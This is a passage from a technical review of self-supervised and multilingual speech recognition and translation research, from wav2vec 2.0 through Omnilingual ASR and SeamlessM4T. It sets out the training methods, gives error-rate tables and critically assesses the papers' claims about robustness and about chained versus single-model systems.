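$$\mathcal{L}_m = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde{q} \in Q_t} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde{q})/\kappa)}$$

Here *c_t* is the Transformer's output at hidden step *t*, *q_t* is the true target, and *Q_t* is the set of 101 candidates. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The constant κ, set to 0.1, amplifies differences in similarity. If *c_t* is equally similar to every candidate, the true one gets a probability of 1/101 and the loss is 4.6. If the similarity is 1 for the true target and 0 for the rest, the probability is 99.5% and the loss is close to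 zero.

A second, smaller term in the loss rewards even use of the codebooks, since the network could otherwise settle on a handful of entries.

Drawing the distractors from the same recording prevents the network from identifying the right candidate by the speaker's voice alone. Quantising the targets has a similar purpose. When Baevski and colleagues used unquantised targets, the network picked the right candidate 78% of the time instead of 62%, but the finished recogniser's WER rose from 8.0% to 8.6%. They suspect that the unquantised targets retained details of the speaker and the background, which made the training task easier but less useful for learning to recognise speech.

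Fine-tuning then turns the network into a speech recogniser. Developers add one layer that maps each *c* to a letter and train the network on transcribed speech with CTC. Only the new layer changes for the first 10,000 updates. After that the Transformer changes too, while the convolutional layers stay fixed.

### Ten minutes of transcripts

Baevski and colleagues pre-trained a 317-million-parameter version on 53,200 hours of English audiobooks, then fine-tuned it on different amounts of transcribed LibriSpeech. The smallest set had 48 recordings totalling ten minutes. Each cell gives the WER on test-clean, then test-other.

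| Transcribed speech | Without a language model | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40.2% / 38.7% | 4.8% / 8.2% |
| 1 hour | 17.2% / 20.3% | 2.9% / 5.8% |
| 10 hours | 6.3% / 10.0% | 2.6% / 4.9% |
| 100 hours | 3.1% / 6.3% | 2.0% / 4.0% |
| 960 hours | 2.2% / 4.5% | 1.8% / 3.3% |

The headline result, the 4.8% in the first row, depends on a language model trained on a large collection of English text. The column beside it shows that with ten minutes of transcripts, the network alone gets two words in five wrong. The language model corrects most of these errors, probably because the raw output is close to phonetic spelling. A language with ten minutes of transcribed speech is unlikely to have a large collection of digital text for training such a model. Ten hours is a more realistic reading of "a little labelled data", and with that much the network does well without a language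 model.

Pre-training matters much less when transcripts are plentiful. With all 960 hours and a language model, the same network without pre-training has a WER of 2.1% on test-clean and 4.6% on test-other, not far behind the last row of the table.

Every stage of this experiment used audiobooks, so it did not test whether the method works under distribution shift, where Whisper's developers expected fine-tuned models to fail.

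### Pre-training on one kind of speech, fine-tuning on another

A year later, a Meta team took up the problem in *Robust wav2vec 2.0* (Hsu, Sriram and colleagues, 2021). They treated each English collection as a domain and varied the pre-training and fine-tuning domains separately. They pre-trained models on all seven combinations of audiobooks (LibriSpeech), TED talks and telephone calls (Switchboard and Fisher). They then fine-tuned separate copies of each model on ten hours from each of the three domains, giving 21 models. They tested these on the same three domains and on three used in neither stage (*Wall Street Journal* readings, Common Voice and European Parliament speeches).

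The table shows the WERs of the seven models fine-tuned on audiobooks.

| Pre-training audio | Telephone calls | *Wall Street Journal* | Common Voice | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 36.5% | 9.2% | 31.5% | 18.5% |
| TED talks | 34.6% | 9.9% | 34.5% | 16.7% |
| Telephone calls | 19.3% | 12.8% | 43.1% | 24.7% |
| Audiobooks, TED talks | 28.9% | 8.0% | 27.3% | 14.4% |
| Audiobooks, telephone calls | 16.1% | 8.7% | 28.3% | 16.2% |
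| TED talks, telephone calls | 17.4% | 9.8% | 32.0% | 16.7% |
| All three | 16.9% | 8.4% | 27.1% | 15.4% |

Training on untranscribed telephone audio sharply reduced the error on telephone calls, even though the only transcripts used in training were of audiobooks. Adding audio from the test domain improved performance in every such comparison across the 21 models.

On the three unfamiliar domains, models pre-trained on two kinds of audio generally did better than models pre-trained on one. Hsu and colleagues report that three kinds beat two on average, but their average includes the domains used in pre-training, so the case for a third kind is weaker than they suggest. On the unfamiliar domains alone, the models fine-tuned on audiobooks or TED talks did about as well, or slightly better, when telephone calls were left out of pre-training. Only the model fine-tuned on telephone calls clearly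 gained from pre-training on all three.

To measure how much of the domain gap untranscribed audio can close, Hsu and colleagues compared the error rates of three models: a baseline (*B*) with no data from the test domain, a top line (*T*) fine-tuned on transcribed audio from that domain, and the proposed model (*P*), which had only untranscribed audio from it.

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{B - P}{B - T}$$

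In the ten-hour experiments the share was at least 73%. A larger model, pre-trained on about 60,000 hours of audiobooks plus telephone calls and Common Voice, then fine-tuned on all of LibriSpeech, gave these results on three telephone test sets:

| Telephone test set | Baseline | Proposed | Top line | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-03 | 27.5% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 73% |
| Switchboard | 19.3% | 9.8% | 4.9% | 66% |
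| CallHome | 26.4% | 14.6% | 9.9% | 72% |

The baseline, the LibriSpeech model from Facebook's earlier study of mixed training sets, was not pre-trained, so some of the improvement must come from pre-training itself rather than from exposure to telephone calls. Each model also used a language model trained on text from the test domain, unlike the wav2vec 2.0 model in the Whisper comparison.

Still, the large model did well on TED talks with no TED audio in either training stage. It got 5.4% of words wrong, slightly fewer than the best model trained on TED transcripts (5.6%).

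Adding a small amount of unlabelled audio from the target domain improves recognition only slightly. Hsu and colleagues started with a model pre-trained on 450 hours of TED talks and fine-tuned on ten hours of them, then added untranscribed audiobooks to the pre-training data. Ten hours of audiobooks lowered the error rate on LibriSpeech's harder validation set from 23.1% to 21.8%, while 960 hours lowered it to 13.2%. When they held the pre-training total at 450 hours, a mixture of three quarters audiobooks and one quarter TED talks gave a lower error rate (14.2%) than audiobooks alone (15.7%). They attribute this to fine-tuning working better when the pre-training data includes the kind of speech used for fine-tuning.

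### Which properties of the audio matter

"Domain" covers speakers, microphones, vocabulary and much else. Sanabria, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tested some of these separately in *Measuring the Impact of Domain Factors in Self-Supervised Pre-Training*. They pre-trained wav2vec 2.0 on synthetic speech, changing one property at a time, then fine-tuned it on ten hours of real audiobooks. The figures are WERs on LibriSpeech's harder validation set. In these runs, the convolutional layers had already been trained on real speech.

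| Change to the pre-training audio | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One synthetic voice instead of 100 | 32.0% | 37.1% |
| Wording of telephone calls instead of audiobooks | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| Words in random order | 35.5% | 36.5% |
| Words synthesised in pairs, which breaks up the rhythm | 35.5% | 42.2% |
| Speech sounds in random order | 35.5% | 46.6% |

Word order hardly matters, and vocabulary matters only a little. The variety of voices matters more, especially when the whole network is trained from scratch. In that case, going from one voice to 100 cut the error from 54.1% to 39.3%, with most of the gain by the fiftieth voice. The order of sounds within words matters most. In the earlier study, pre-training on real telephone calls instead of audiobooks had nearly doubled the error on audiobooks, so most of that increase must have come from how the calls sounded rather than what people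 said.

Synthetic speech is a poor substitute for real speech. The same network had an error of 19.8% when pre-trained on real recordings, far below every figure in the table. Sanabria and colleagues also did not vary microphones or rooms. Still, their results suggest that in pre-training audio for a neglected language, a narrow subject is tolerable, while a single narrator is a more serious limitation.

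### From English to a thousand languages

The next step was to pre-train one network on many languages at once. Babu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *XLS-R*, kept wav2vec 2.0's method and used 436,000 hours in 128 languages, with models of up to 2 billion parameters. The audio was very lopsided. European Parliament recordings made up 372,000 hours, and 88 of the languages had less than 100 hours each. To compensate, the training program drew from each language *l* with a probability that grows with the square root of its share of the audio:

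$$p_l \propto \left(\frac{n_l}{N}\right)^{0.5}$$

Here *n_l* is the number of hours of audio in the language and *N* is the total number of hours. A language with a hundredth as much audio as another therefore appears a tenth as often.

On Multilingual LibriSpeech, the one-billion-parameter XLS-R averaged a WER of 10.9% after fine-tuning on ten hours per language. Earlier models trained on all the available transcripts, from 104 hours of Polish to 44,700 hours of English, averaged 10.7%. Training data in one language also improved recognition of others. XLS-R and its predecessor were both trained on only about 11 hours of Kyrgyz, yet the share of Kyrgyz speech sounds transcribed wrongly fell from 6.1% to 4.0% with the largest XLS-R.

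Training one model on many languages made it less accurate on English. With 317 million parameters and ten hours of transcripts, XLS-R got 8.3% of words wrong on LibriSpeech test-clean, against 5.6% for an English-only wav2vec 2.0 of the same size. Increasing XLS-R to a billion parameters lowered its error rate to 5.9%. Babu and colleagues conclude that languages compete for capacity in a small network and that a larger network can largely overcome this problem.

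In *Google USM*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2023) pre-trained the 2-billion-parameter encoder of Google's Universal Speech Model (USM) on far more audio, 12 million hours from YouTube. They describe the audio as covering over 300 languages, but all except about 100,000 hours was in 55 of them. Their method replaces wav2vec 2.0's learned codebooks with fixed random ones, and the network predicts which codebook entry each hidden stretch of audio belongs to. This removes a component that becomes hard to tune at large scale. An optional later stage also trains the encoder on 28 billion written sentences.

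USM provides the best test of this approach against Whisper's. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 90,000 hours of YouTube videos with user-uploaded transcripts, much the same kind of data as Whisper's, plus 100,000 hours of English with machine-made transcripts. Neither USM nor Whisper had trained on FLEURS. On the 62 FLEURS languages that both cover, USM's WER was 12.5% and Whisper large-v2's was 36.6%. USM's WER was also lower on CORAAL's interviews (11.2% against 13.2%) and on a mixture of standard English collections (10.5% against 11.5%). The two models differ in design and size as well as pre-training, but USM's lead outside English is large enough to be some evidence for pre-training on unlabelled audio.

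The remaining obstacle was languages with no transcripts. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small add-on to USM with ten hours of FLEURS speech per language, used the adapted model to transcribe YouTube audio, and trained a new model on those pseudo-labels. For Shona, the adapted model had a WER of 29.1% and the new model 22.2%, compared with 121% for Whisper. For Pashto, the new model reduced WER only from 36.0% to 35.4%.

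For the Massively Multilingual Speech project (MMS), Pratap and colleagues at Meta collected transcribed speech in over a thousand languages from recordings of people reading the New Testament. The audio came in chapters averaging 6.7 minutes, and the text did not mark when each verse began, so they trained a CTC model on 8,000 hours in 127 languages to align the two. A wildcard symbol absorbed speech that was missing from the text, such as the reader announcing the chapter. They then trained a better alignment model on the most confident matches and repeated the process. To filter the result, they trained a recogniser on half of each language's data, used it to transcribe the other half, and discarded passages where its output matched the text badly.

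Pratap and colleagues assembled 44,700 hours of transcribed speech in 1,107 languages, about 40 hours per language. They used it to fine-tune a one-billion-parameter wav2vec 2.0 model that had been pre-trained on about 491,000 hours of speech in 1,406 languages. They report a word error rate less than half of Whisper's on 54 languages from the FLEURS benchmark.

Nearly every Bible recording has a single speaker, often a man, and 38% of the languages have only dramatised versions with background music. If Sanabria and colleagues are right, the lack of voices is a worse problem than the scriptural vocabulary, at least in pre-training. The thousand other narrators in the pre-training data may partly make up for it, but a developer who fine-tunes on one narrator's language has only that narrator's voice.

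### Omnilingual ASR

In November 2025 Meta released a speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no recogniser had covered before. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Omnilingual ASR*, scaled wav2vec 2.0 from 300 million to 7 billion parameters and pre-trained it on 4.3 million hours of audio. The error figures in this table come from different tests, and each is either the result the team led with or the one it could best compare.

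| Model | Untranscribed audio | Largest encoder | Languages | Headline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 (2020) | 53,200 hours | 317 million | English | 1.8% WER, LibriSpeech test-clean |
| XLS-R (2021) | 436,000 hours | 2 billion | 128 in pre-training | 10.9% WER, Multilingual LibriSpeech |
| USM (2023) | 12 million hours | 2 billion | 102 after fine-tuning | 6.5% CER, FLEURS |
| MMS (2023) | 491,000 hours | 1 billion | 1,107 | 6.3% CER, FLEURS |
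| Omnilingual ASR (2025) | 4.3 million hours | 7 billion | over 1,600 | 6.1% CER, FLEURS |

For fine-tuning, the team combined public collections, the MMS readings and new recordings. They give the total as 120,710 hours, but the entries in their breakdown add up to 177,700. The most distinctive part is 3,350 hours of spontaneous speech in 348 languages, for which they paid local speakers to answer open-ended questions. Labelling the languages was difficult, and a check of 206 languages found wrong language codes in 20.

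One kind of Omnilingual recogniser adds a single CTC layer to the encoder. The other adds a 12-layer autoregressive Transformer decoder that generates the transcript character by character. Keren and colleagues call this version LLM-ASR because the decoder has the same design as a large language model. The decoder can also take a code for the language and script, which cut the character error rate on Common Voice from 11.8% to 7.9%, mostly by preventing output in the wrong alphabet.

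The comparison with Whisper uses CER and only languages that Whisper supports.

| Test (number of languages) | Whisper large-v3 | Omnilingual, 300M CTC | Omnilingual, 7B LLM-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Testament readings (66) | 30.9% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| FLEURS (81) | 22.6% | 11.8% | 5.6% |
| Common Voice (76) | 55.6% | 17.6% | 6.4% |
| Multilingual LibriSpeech (8) | 2.0% | 4.1% | 2.4% |

Omnilingual ASR trained on the training portions of all four collections, so this comparison is much less even than USM's. A few languages that Whisper barely handles also inflate its averages. Counting the languages in which each model did better is fairer in that respect. The 7B model won in 65 of the 81 FLEURS languages, and in 24 of the 34 that are among the world's 50 most spoken. Whisper kept its lead on Multilingual LibriSpeech, where all eight languages are European and have plenty of transcripts.

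The 7B model beat the other two systems by small margins. Its CER across all 102 FLEURS languages was 6.2%, or 6.1% with an added language model, compared with 6.5% for the best version of USM and 6.3% for MMS. On the New Testament readings, it beat MMS by 1.9% to 2.1%. Keren and colleagues credit encoder size for the win over USM, which had almost three times as much untranscribed audio. Their 3B version did worse than USM's best, at 6.7%, which fits that explanation.

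The Omnilingual team also compared the encoders more cleanly by fine-tuning XLS-R, MMS and its own encoder on identical transcribed data. At one billion parameters, XLS-R and MMS both had a character error rate of 10.2% on FLEURS, while the Omnilingual encoder, pretrained on about nine times as much untranscribed audio, had 8.9%. The seven-billion-parameter Omnilingual encoder lowered the rate to 7.5%.

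Accuracy depends heavily on how much transcribed speech a language has. Keren and colleagues count the languages in which the 7B model gets at most about one character in ten wrong.

| Transcribed speech | Languages | CER below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50 hours | 249 | 236 (95%) |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 (95%) |
| Under 10 hours | 546 | 195 (36%) |

The average CER was 3.1% in the first group and 18.0% in the last. The threshold is lenient, since USM had a WER of 17.4% on FLEURS with a CER of only 6.5%. The middle row is the most surprising and needs the most caution. MMS supplied about 40 hours per language for over a thousand languages, so most of the 881 must be included because of Bible readings by the same few narrators, and much of their test material must come from those readings too.

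### Transcribing a language from a few examples

Even this system leaves out about five thousand languages. For these, Keren and colleagues trained a version of LLM-ASR that takes transcribed examples along with the recording. During training, the decoder receives several recordings in one language, each followed by its transcript, and then one more recording whose transcript it must write. Each character it writes therefore depends on the examples, the new recording and the text so far.

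Because the languages keep changing during training, the decoder learns to infer a spelling system from the examples. A speaker of an unsupported language can then add it by supplying a few transcribed recordings, without retraining the model.

To test this, the team withheld the transcribed data for 32 languages. On these languages, the ordinary CTC model had a character error rate of 26.3% and the ordinary LLM-ASR model had 31.0%. The version given examples had 17.6% with five and 14.4% with ten. In German, one of the withheld languages, the CTC model transcribed "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next") as "vas comt als nekstes", and the version given examples wrote "was komt als nächstes".

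That is a large improvement, but about one character in seven is still wrong. The conditions were also favourable, because the examples came from the same collection as the test recording. The encoder's pre-training data probably included the 32 languages too, since Keren and colleagues describe no separate pre-training run without them. Error rates could be higher for a language that no part of the system was trained on.

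The choice of examples makes some difference. In a second experiment with another 32 languages, picking examples similar in meaning to the test recording cut the error on New Testament readings from 17.9% to 15.9%. As a check, the team used the test recording and its correct transcript as all five examples. The error was still 11.6% on the New Testament readings and 16.4% on FLEURS, so the decoder only partly uses the examples it receives.

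### Unfamiliar recordings and noise

Keren and colleagues also tested whether the system works on new kinds of audio in languages it was trained on. They trained a smaller CTC model several times, leaving out a different collection each time, and once on New Testament readings alone. These are CERs on the collection left out.

| Collection | Trained on everything | Trained on everything else | Trained on New Testament only |
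|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual LibriSpeech | 3.3% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| FLEURS | 12.0% | 21.0% | 35.7% |
| Common Voice | 19.6% | 33.5% | 43.4% |

Variety in the training data helps a great deal, as it did in Hsu and colleagues' experiments. But when FLEURS is left out of training, the error on FLEURS rises by three quarters, even though the test consists of sentences read aloud. A good part of Omnilingual ASR's lead over Whisper on FLEURS must therefore come from having trained on matching recordings.

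Spontaneous speech was harder still. The team trained the 7B LLM-ASR model with and without the newly collected recordings, which include the commissioned speech and recent Common Voice additions. For 13 languages that other collections already covered, the CER on the new recordings was 39.5% without them in training and 11.5% with them. Even after 4.3 million hours of pre-training, a model can make many errors in a supported language if its training left out the kind of speech being transcribed.

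The results look better for background noise. The team used software to estimate the noise in each test recording and sorted the recordings by noise level. Errors were highest in the noisiest 1%. In the next noisiest 4%, the LLM-ASR model's CER was at or below 10% for languages at every resource level, and it barely changed in quieter recordings. However, many of these collections consist of clean recordings of people reading, so a recording can rank among the noisiest 5% without being very noisy.

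In the last experiment, Keren and colleagues returned to the original method of pre-training a model and then fine-tuning it on a few hours of transcripts. They fine-tuned small models separately for 11 languages, using between five and ten hours for each. The 300-million-parameter CTC model's error fell from 15.3% to 5.8% in Central Kurdish and from 10.4% to 2.9% in Upper Sorbian. In six of the 11 languages, this small fine-tuned model beat the general 7-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning took about an hour on 32 graphics processors, and the resulting models can run on modest hardware.

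Outside researchers have done less testing on most of these languages. Even in 2026, the Open ASR Leaderboard's multilingual test covered only five, all major European languages.

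## SeamlessM4T and the case for training on speech and text together

Developers usually build speech translation systems by chaining separate programs in what researchers call a cascade. A recogniser transcribes the speech, a text translator translates the transcript and, if the listener wants audio, a speech synthesiser reads out the result. *SeamlessM4T* (Barrault, Chung and colleagues, 2023) argues that one model trained on speech and text together can replace the cascade. The model, from Meta, transcribes and translates, and it can take in and produce both speech and text.

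### The argument against chaining

A chain passes on a single transcript, mistakes included. Suppose a speaker says "the boat needs new sails" and the recogniser writes "new sales". The translator receives only the text, so the French version has *ventes* (things sold) instead of *voiles* (sails), and no later step can repair it. An ideal translator would weigh every possible transcript *t* of the audio *x* before choosing a translation *y*:

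$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid t, x)$$

A chain keeps only the likeliest *t* and then discards *x*. A single model can learn *p(y | x)* directly.

Barrault and colleagues argue that chains also lose accuracy because recognisers are often poor outside English and because separately trained parts may not suit each other, as when a recogniser trained on Wikipedia feeds a translator designed for conversation.

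A model trained on speech and text together can use plentiful translated text to help make up for the scarcity of translated speech. For English and Italian, developers have more than 128 million pairs of matching sentences but only about 2 million pairs of English text and Italian audio, according to the SEAMLESS Communication Team (2025) in the *Nature* article *Joint speech and text machine translation for up to 100 languages*. The model can learn to translate mainly from text, and use the audio to learn how speech maps onto what it has learned.

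Meta's researchers conceded in 2023 that earlier single models had not matched chains of separate models, which can combine the best available recogniser and translator.

### How the model works

SeamlessM4T version 1 came out in August 2023 with 1.2 billion or 2.3 billion parameters. *Seamless* (Barrault, Chung and colleagues, 2023) describes version 2, which also has 2.3 billion. Details here refer to version 2 unless stated otherwise.

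SeamlessM4T processes speech with an encoder called w2v-BERT 2.0, which has 24 layers and about 600 million parameters. Like wav2vec 2.0, the encoder learned from unlabelled audio. Its training data covered at least 143 languages and grew from 1 million hours for SeamlessM4T version 1 to 4.5 million for version 2. A small adapter then shortens the encoder's output, because a recording has far more time steps than its transcript has words.

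The text half began as a separate translator with 1.3 billion parameters. Meta trained it on data from No Language Left Behind (NLLB), its earlier text translation project covering 200 languages. The developers connected the speech encoder to this translator's decoder, so that the same decoder writes the output whether the input is a recording or a sentence. They then trained the combined model on triples of a recording, its transcript and a translation, using three losses:

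$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{speech}} = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x^{\text{speech}})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x^{\text{text}})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\cdot \mid y_{<i}, x^{\text{text}}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid y_{<i}, x^{\text{speech}})\,\big]$$

The first two terms reward the model for predicting the correct next token *y_i*, given either the recording or the transcript. In the third, *D*_KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and equals zero when they agree. This term transfers knowledge from text to speech by pushing the model's predictions from audio towards its predictions from text, including the probabilities of alternative words that would be nearly as good. Training treats transcription as translation into the same language and gives it a smaller weight.

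To find more training pairs, the developers searched the web for recordings and sentences that happened to mean the same thing. Their tool, SONAR, converts a sentence in any supported language, spoken or written, into one vector, and places sentences with similar meanings close together. Its speech encoders learned to give each recording the same vector as its transcript, so they needed no translations. For a recording *x* and a sentence *y*, the search program divides their similarity by the average similarity of the closest rival matches:

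$$\text{score}(x,y) = \frac{\cos(x,y)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(m(x) + m(y)\big)}$$

Here *m(x)* is the mean similarity between *x* and its 16 nearest neighbours in the other language, and *m(y)* is the same for *y*. If a pair has a similarity of 0.8 and the neighbours average 0.6, the score is 1.33. If the neighbours average 0.75, the score is only 1.07, because the pair is only slightly more similar than the other candidates. The developers kept pairs above 1.15, a threshold they chose after inspecting a limited sample by hand.

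The first search produced about 470,000 hours in 37 languages. A second search added 114,800 hours and raised the number of languages to 76. Only the better matches went into training, and they made up a small part of the audio used to teach version 2 to transcribe speech and translate it into text.

| Source of the text paired with the audio | Hours |
|---|---|
| Transcripts, for speech recognition | 47,300 |
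| Human translations | 22,900 |
| Machine translations of transcripts | 237,100 |
| Automatic alignment | 44,100 |

NLLB therefore produced the translations for two thirds of the training hours from existing transcripts. SeamlessM4T was meant to replace the chain of speech recognition followed by text translation, but it learned largely from the output of a text translation model. Where the transcripts were correct, it avoided recognition errors, but it was still trained on NLLB's mistakes.

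To produce speech, SeamlessM4T first writes the translated text, then converts it into acoustic units, which a synthesiser turns into sound. To define the units, the developers ran recordings through XLS-R and sorted its features into 10,000 clusters, each standing for a short piece of sound. Version 1 generated the units one at a time, in sequences about 25 times as long as the text, and often cut the sequences short or invented units. Version 2 predicts how long each character should last and then produces all the units at once, which made speech translation three times faster. In tests of this component, a recogniser's transcripts of the generated speech had a WER of 13.4% with the new method, compared with 20.8% with the old one.

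| Task | Input languages | Output languages |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to translated text | 101 | 96 |
| Speech to translated speech | 101 | 36 |
| Speech recognition | 96 | same as input |
| Text to translated text | 96 | 96 |
| Text to translated speech | 96 | 36 |

These counts include English. For 13 of the spoken languages, including Shona and Xhosa, the developers had neither human translations nor machine translations of transcripts to train on, so the model translates from those languages zero-shot.

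### Results against chained systems

The developers compared SeamlessM4T with Whisper large-v2 translating by itself, and with a chain in which Whisper transcribes the speech and NLLB's 3.3-billion-parameter model translates the text. The table gives BLEU scores on FLEURS. For spoken output, a recogniser transcribes the translated speech before it is scored.

| System | Speech to English text | English speech to other text | Speech to English speech | English speech to other speech |
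|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 17.9 | – | 17.8 | – |
| Whisper large-v2 + NLLB | 22.7 | 22.4 | 23.7 | 22.7 |
| SeamlessM4T version 1 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 25.8 | 20.9 |
| SeamlessM4T version 2 | 26.6 | 22.2 | 29.7 | 26.1 |

Version 2 is clearly better than the chain at translating into English text, though it has less than half as many parameters. The two perform about equally when translating from English. This fits the argument about accumulating errors, because Whisper makes few mistakes in English that could carry over into the translation. Across the 77 FLEURS languages that both models support, however, Whisper large-v2 has a WER of 41.7%, compared with 18.5% for SeamlessM4T version 2.

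But the same pattern weakens the case against chaining itself. Every chain in the comparison relies on Whisper, so some of SeamlessM4T's lead must come from having a better recogniser for many languages. A chain that used SeamlessM4T to transcribe and NLLB to translate would be a better test of whether doing both steps in one model helps.

The evidence for shared knowledge is more convincing for speech than for text. Version 2 scores 28.2 BLEU when translating into English from languages with little translated speech, compared with 16.1 for Whisper. The gap is smaller for languages with plenty of translated speech, where version 2 scores 28.8 and Whisper 24.2. Text translation gained little, as version 2 scores 59.2 into English on chrF, which counts overlapping strings of characters, and NLLB's text-only model with 1.3 billion parameters scores 59.3.

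Version 1 of SeamlessM4T did less well against Whisper when human raters scored how well translations preserved meaning, on a scale of 1 to 5, than it did on BLEU. For speech translated into English text, SeamlessM4T scored much higher than Whisper in Swahili (4.03 to 1.65) and Bengali (4.03 to 2.84), but lower in Japanese (3.18 to 3.77) and Korean (4.26 to 4.65). For spoken English output, it averaged 3.87, below the 4.04 of Whisper joined to a synthesiser, even though its BLEU score was 8 points higher. Barrault and colleagues examined 25 SeamlessM4T translations that raters had marked much lower as speech than as text, and found that about half were missing their final phrase, which lowers BLEU only slightly but can change the meaning.

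Version 2 appears to have fixed much of this. The SEAMLESS Communication Team report that raters preferred it in both directions to the full chain of Whisper, NLLB and a synthesiser, by about half a point for spoken output.

### The noise and speaker tests

The *Nature* article's abstract describes SeamlessM4T as about 50% more resilient to background noise and speaker variation than "the previous state-of-the-art systems". The comparison model was Whisper large-v2, and the 50% is a single rounded figure for two separate results.

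For the noise test, the developers mixed FLEURS recordings with clips from the "noise" and "music" sections of MUSAN, a public sound collection. They lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from 10 to −20 decibels in steps of 5. At −20, the noise has a hundred times the power of the speech. They tested recognition and translation into English for French, Spanish, Modern Standard Arabic and Russian. They chose languages with plenty of training data because both models already struggled with clean recordings in many others.

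For speaker variation, they used the fact that up to three people read each FLEURS sentence aloud. They scored each output with chrF, grouped the scores by sentence, and divided the standard deviation in each group by its mean:

$$\text{CoefVar} = \frac{1}{|G'|}\sum_{g \in G'} \frac{\text{standard deviation}(g)}{\text{mean}(g)}$$

Here *G′* is the set of sentences with at least two speakers and a mean score above zero. A model that does equally well with every speaker scores zero. This test covered 77 languages for translation and 78 for recognition.

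| Improvement over Whisper large-v2 | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, translation | 33.3% | 53.2% |
| Noise, recognition | 42.2% | 50.5% |
| Noise, headline figure | 38% | 42% |
| Speaker variation, headline figure | 49% | 66% |

Version 1's headline figure for noise is the average of the two results above it. In Version 2, Barrault and colleagues report 53.2% and 50.5% in their results but 42% in their summary, and the *Nature* article repeats the 42%.

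All these percentages are relative, and they compare how well the models perform in noise, not how much noise harms them. Suppose noise raises one recogniser's WER from 10% to 50% and another's from 6% to 30%. The second makes 40% fewer errors than the first in both quiet and noise, and both error rates grow fivefold. SeamlessM4T may well lose less accuracy to noise than Whisper does, but an average advantage in noise cannot establish that.

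The noise is stronger than the speech at four of the seven noise levels. Relative gains can mislead there, since an improvement from 1 BLEU to 2 counts as 100% although both translations are useless. The translation results also depend on both recognition and translation ability, so a better translator scores higher even when it has recognised the same words. The recognition results avoid that problem and still favour SeamlessM4T, so they are the better evidence.

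As in OpenAI's pub-noise test of Whisper, the developers added the noise afterwards to recordings of people reading aloud. They also left out MUSAN's speech section, so the test does not cover other people talking in the background. Most importantly for the argument about chains, the test compares SeamlessM4T with Whisper alone, so it gives no evidence on whether noise would harm a chain of Whisper and NLLB more than it harms SeamlessM4T.

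The speaker results are more convincing. The coefficient of variation favors accurate models because it divides the spread in scores by the mean. But in recognition, Whisper had a coefficient of 17.0% and a mean chrF of 58.7, while SeamlessM4T v2 had 4.0% and 79.2. Multiplying each pair gives a typical spread of about 10 points for Whisper and 3 for SeamlessM4T v2, so the spread itself was about two thirds smaller. However, only two or three people read each sentence, which is enough to show that a model's accuracy varies between speakers but not whether it fails people with a particular accent or speech disorder.

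Meta also found that keeping a speaker's voice can reduce robustness. SeamlessM4T's acoustic units carry little of the original tone, so Meta built an add-on to copy the speaker's vocal style into the translation. Raters' scores for matching emotion rose from 2.58 to 3.18 out of 4, but sound quality fell from 4.42 to 3.64 out of 5. Barrault and colleagues attribute this drop partly to the add-on copying noise from the original recording along with the voice.

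### Chains in 2025 and 2026

Outside Meta, many researchers still prefer chains. *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation* (2025) compares several systems on English to German. The study's own single models, which join a speech encoder to a large language model, beat SeamlessM4T every time but did worse than a chain of Whisper and NLLB. However, its discussion of limitations says the single models beat the chain, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. The paper also notes that every entry in the offline section of the 2024 IWSLT speech translation competition was a chain. English input suits chains, as Meta's own results suggest, so this comparison doesn't show which approach is better for languages that Whisper transcribes badly.

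Chains have practical advantages too. *SpeechT* (2025) notes that developers can improve each part separately and plug in a translator specialised in law or medicine. *Overcoming Latency Bottlenecks in On-Device Speech Translation* (2025) says single models are smaller and have less delay, but argues that separate training suits language pairs with little translated audio. This is nearly the opposite of Meta's argument about scarce data. Both arguments can hold if the single model can also learn from text, which SeamlessM4T's shared decoder is designed to allow.

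Developers can also reduce the build-up of errors while keeping the chain. Min, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When End-to-End is Overkill*, trace the build-up mainly to recordings that sound alike but are transcribed as very different text, such as "sails" and "sales". They therefore give the translator several candidate transcripts along with features from the audio, so that it can choose the wording that makes sense. In terms of the formula above, this restores some of the alternatives that an ordinary chain discards.

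The most direct recent test of chains in noise is *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026), though it did not cover translation or SeamlessM4T. Billa compared four language models that accept audio directly with chains in which Whisper transcribed the audio for a text-only language model. The tasks included judging whether a sentence was positive or negative and answering common-sense questions. Billa used synthetic voices and added the babble of many talkers at 15, 10, 5 and 0 decibels.

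At 0 decibels, the main chain lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the task. The direct models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on sentiment and common-sense questions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash began 2 points ahead of the chain on sentiment and ended 5.6 points behind.

In two of the direct models, Billa also found transcript words emerging in the internal layers, and erasing the text information there made the answers worse. These models were in effect transcribing the speech internally, so they could make recognition errors just as a chain does. Billa attributes the chains' resistance to noise to Whisper's varied training audio. If that is right, this resistance depends more on how the audio-processing part was trained than on whether a system is one model or several.

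## The case for smaller, curated training sets

Whisper, SeamlessM4T and the later wav2vec models were trained on hundreds of thousands or millions of hours of audio. Puvvada, Żelasko and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less is More* that a recogniser can match them with far less data. Their model, NVIDIA's Canary, was trained on about 86,000 hours and made fewer errors than Whisper large-v3, which was trained on 5 million.

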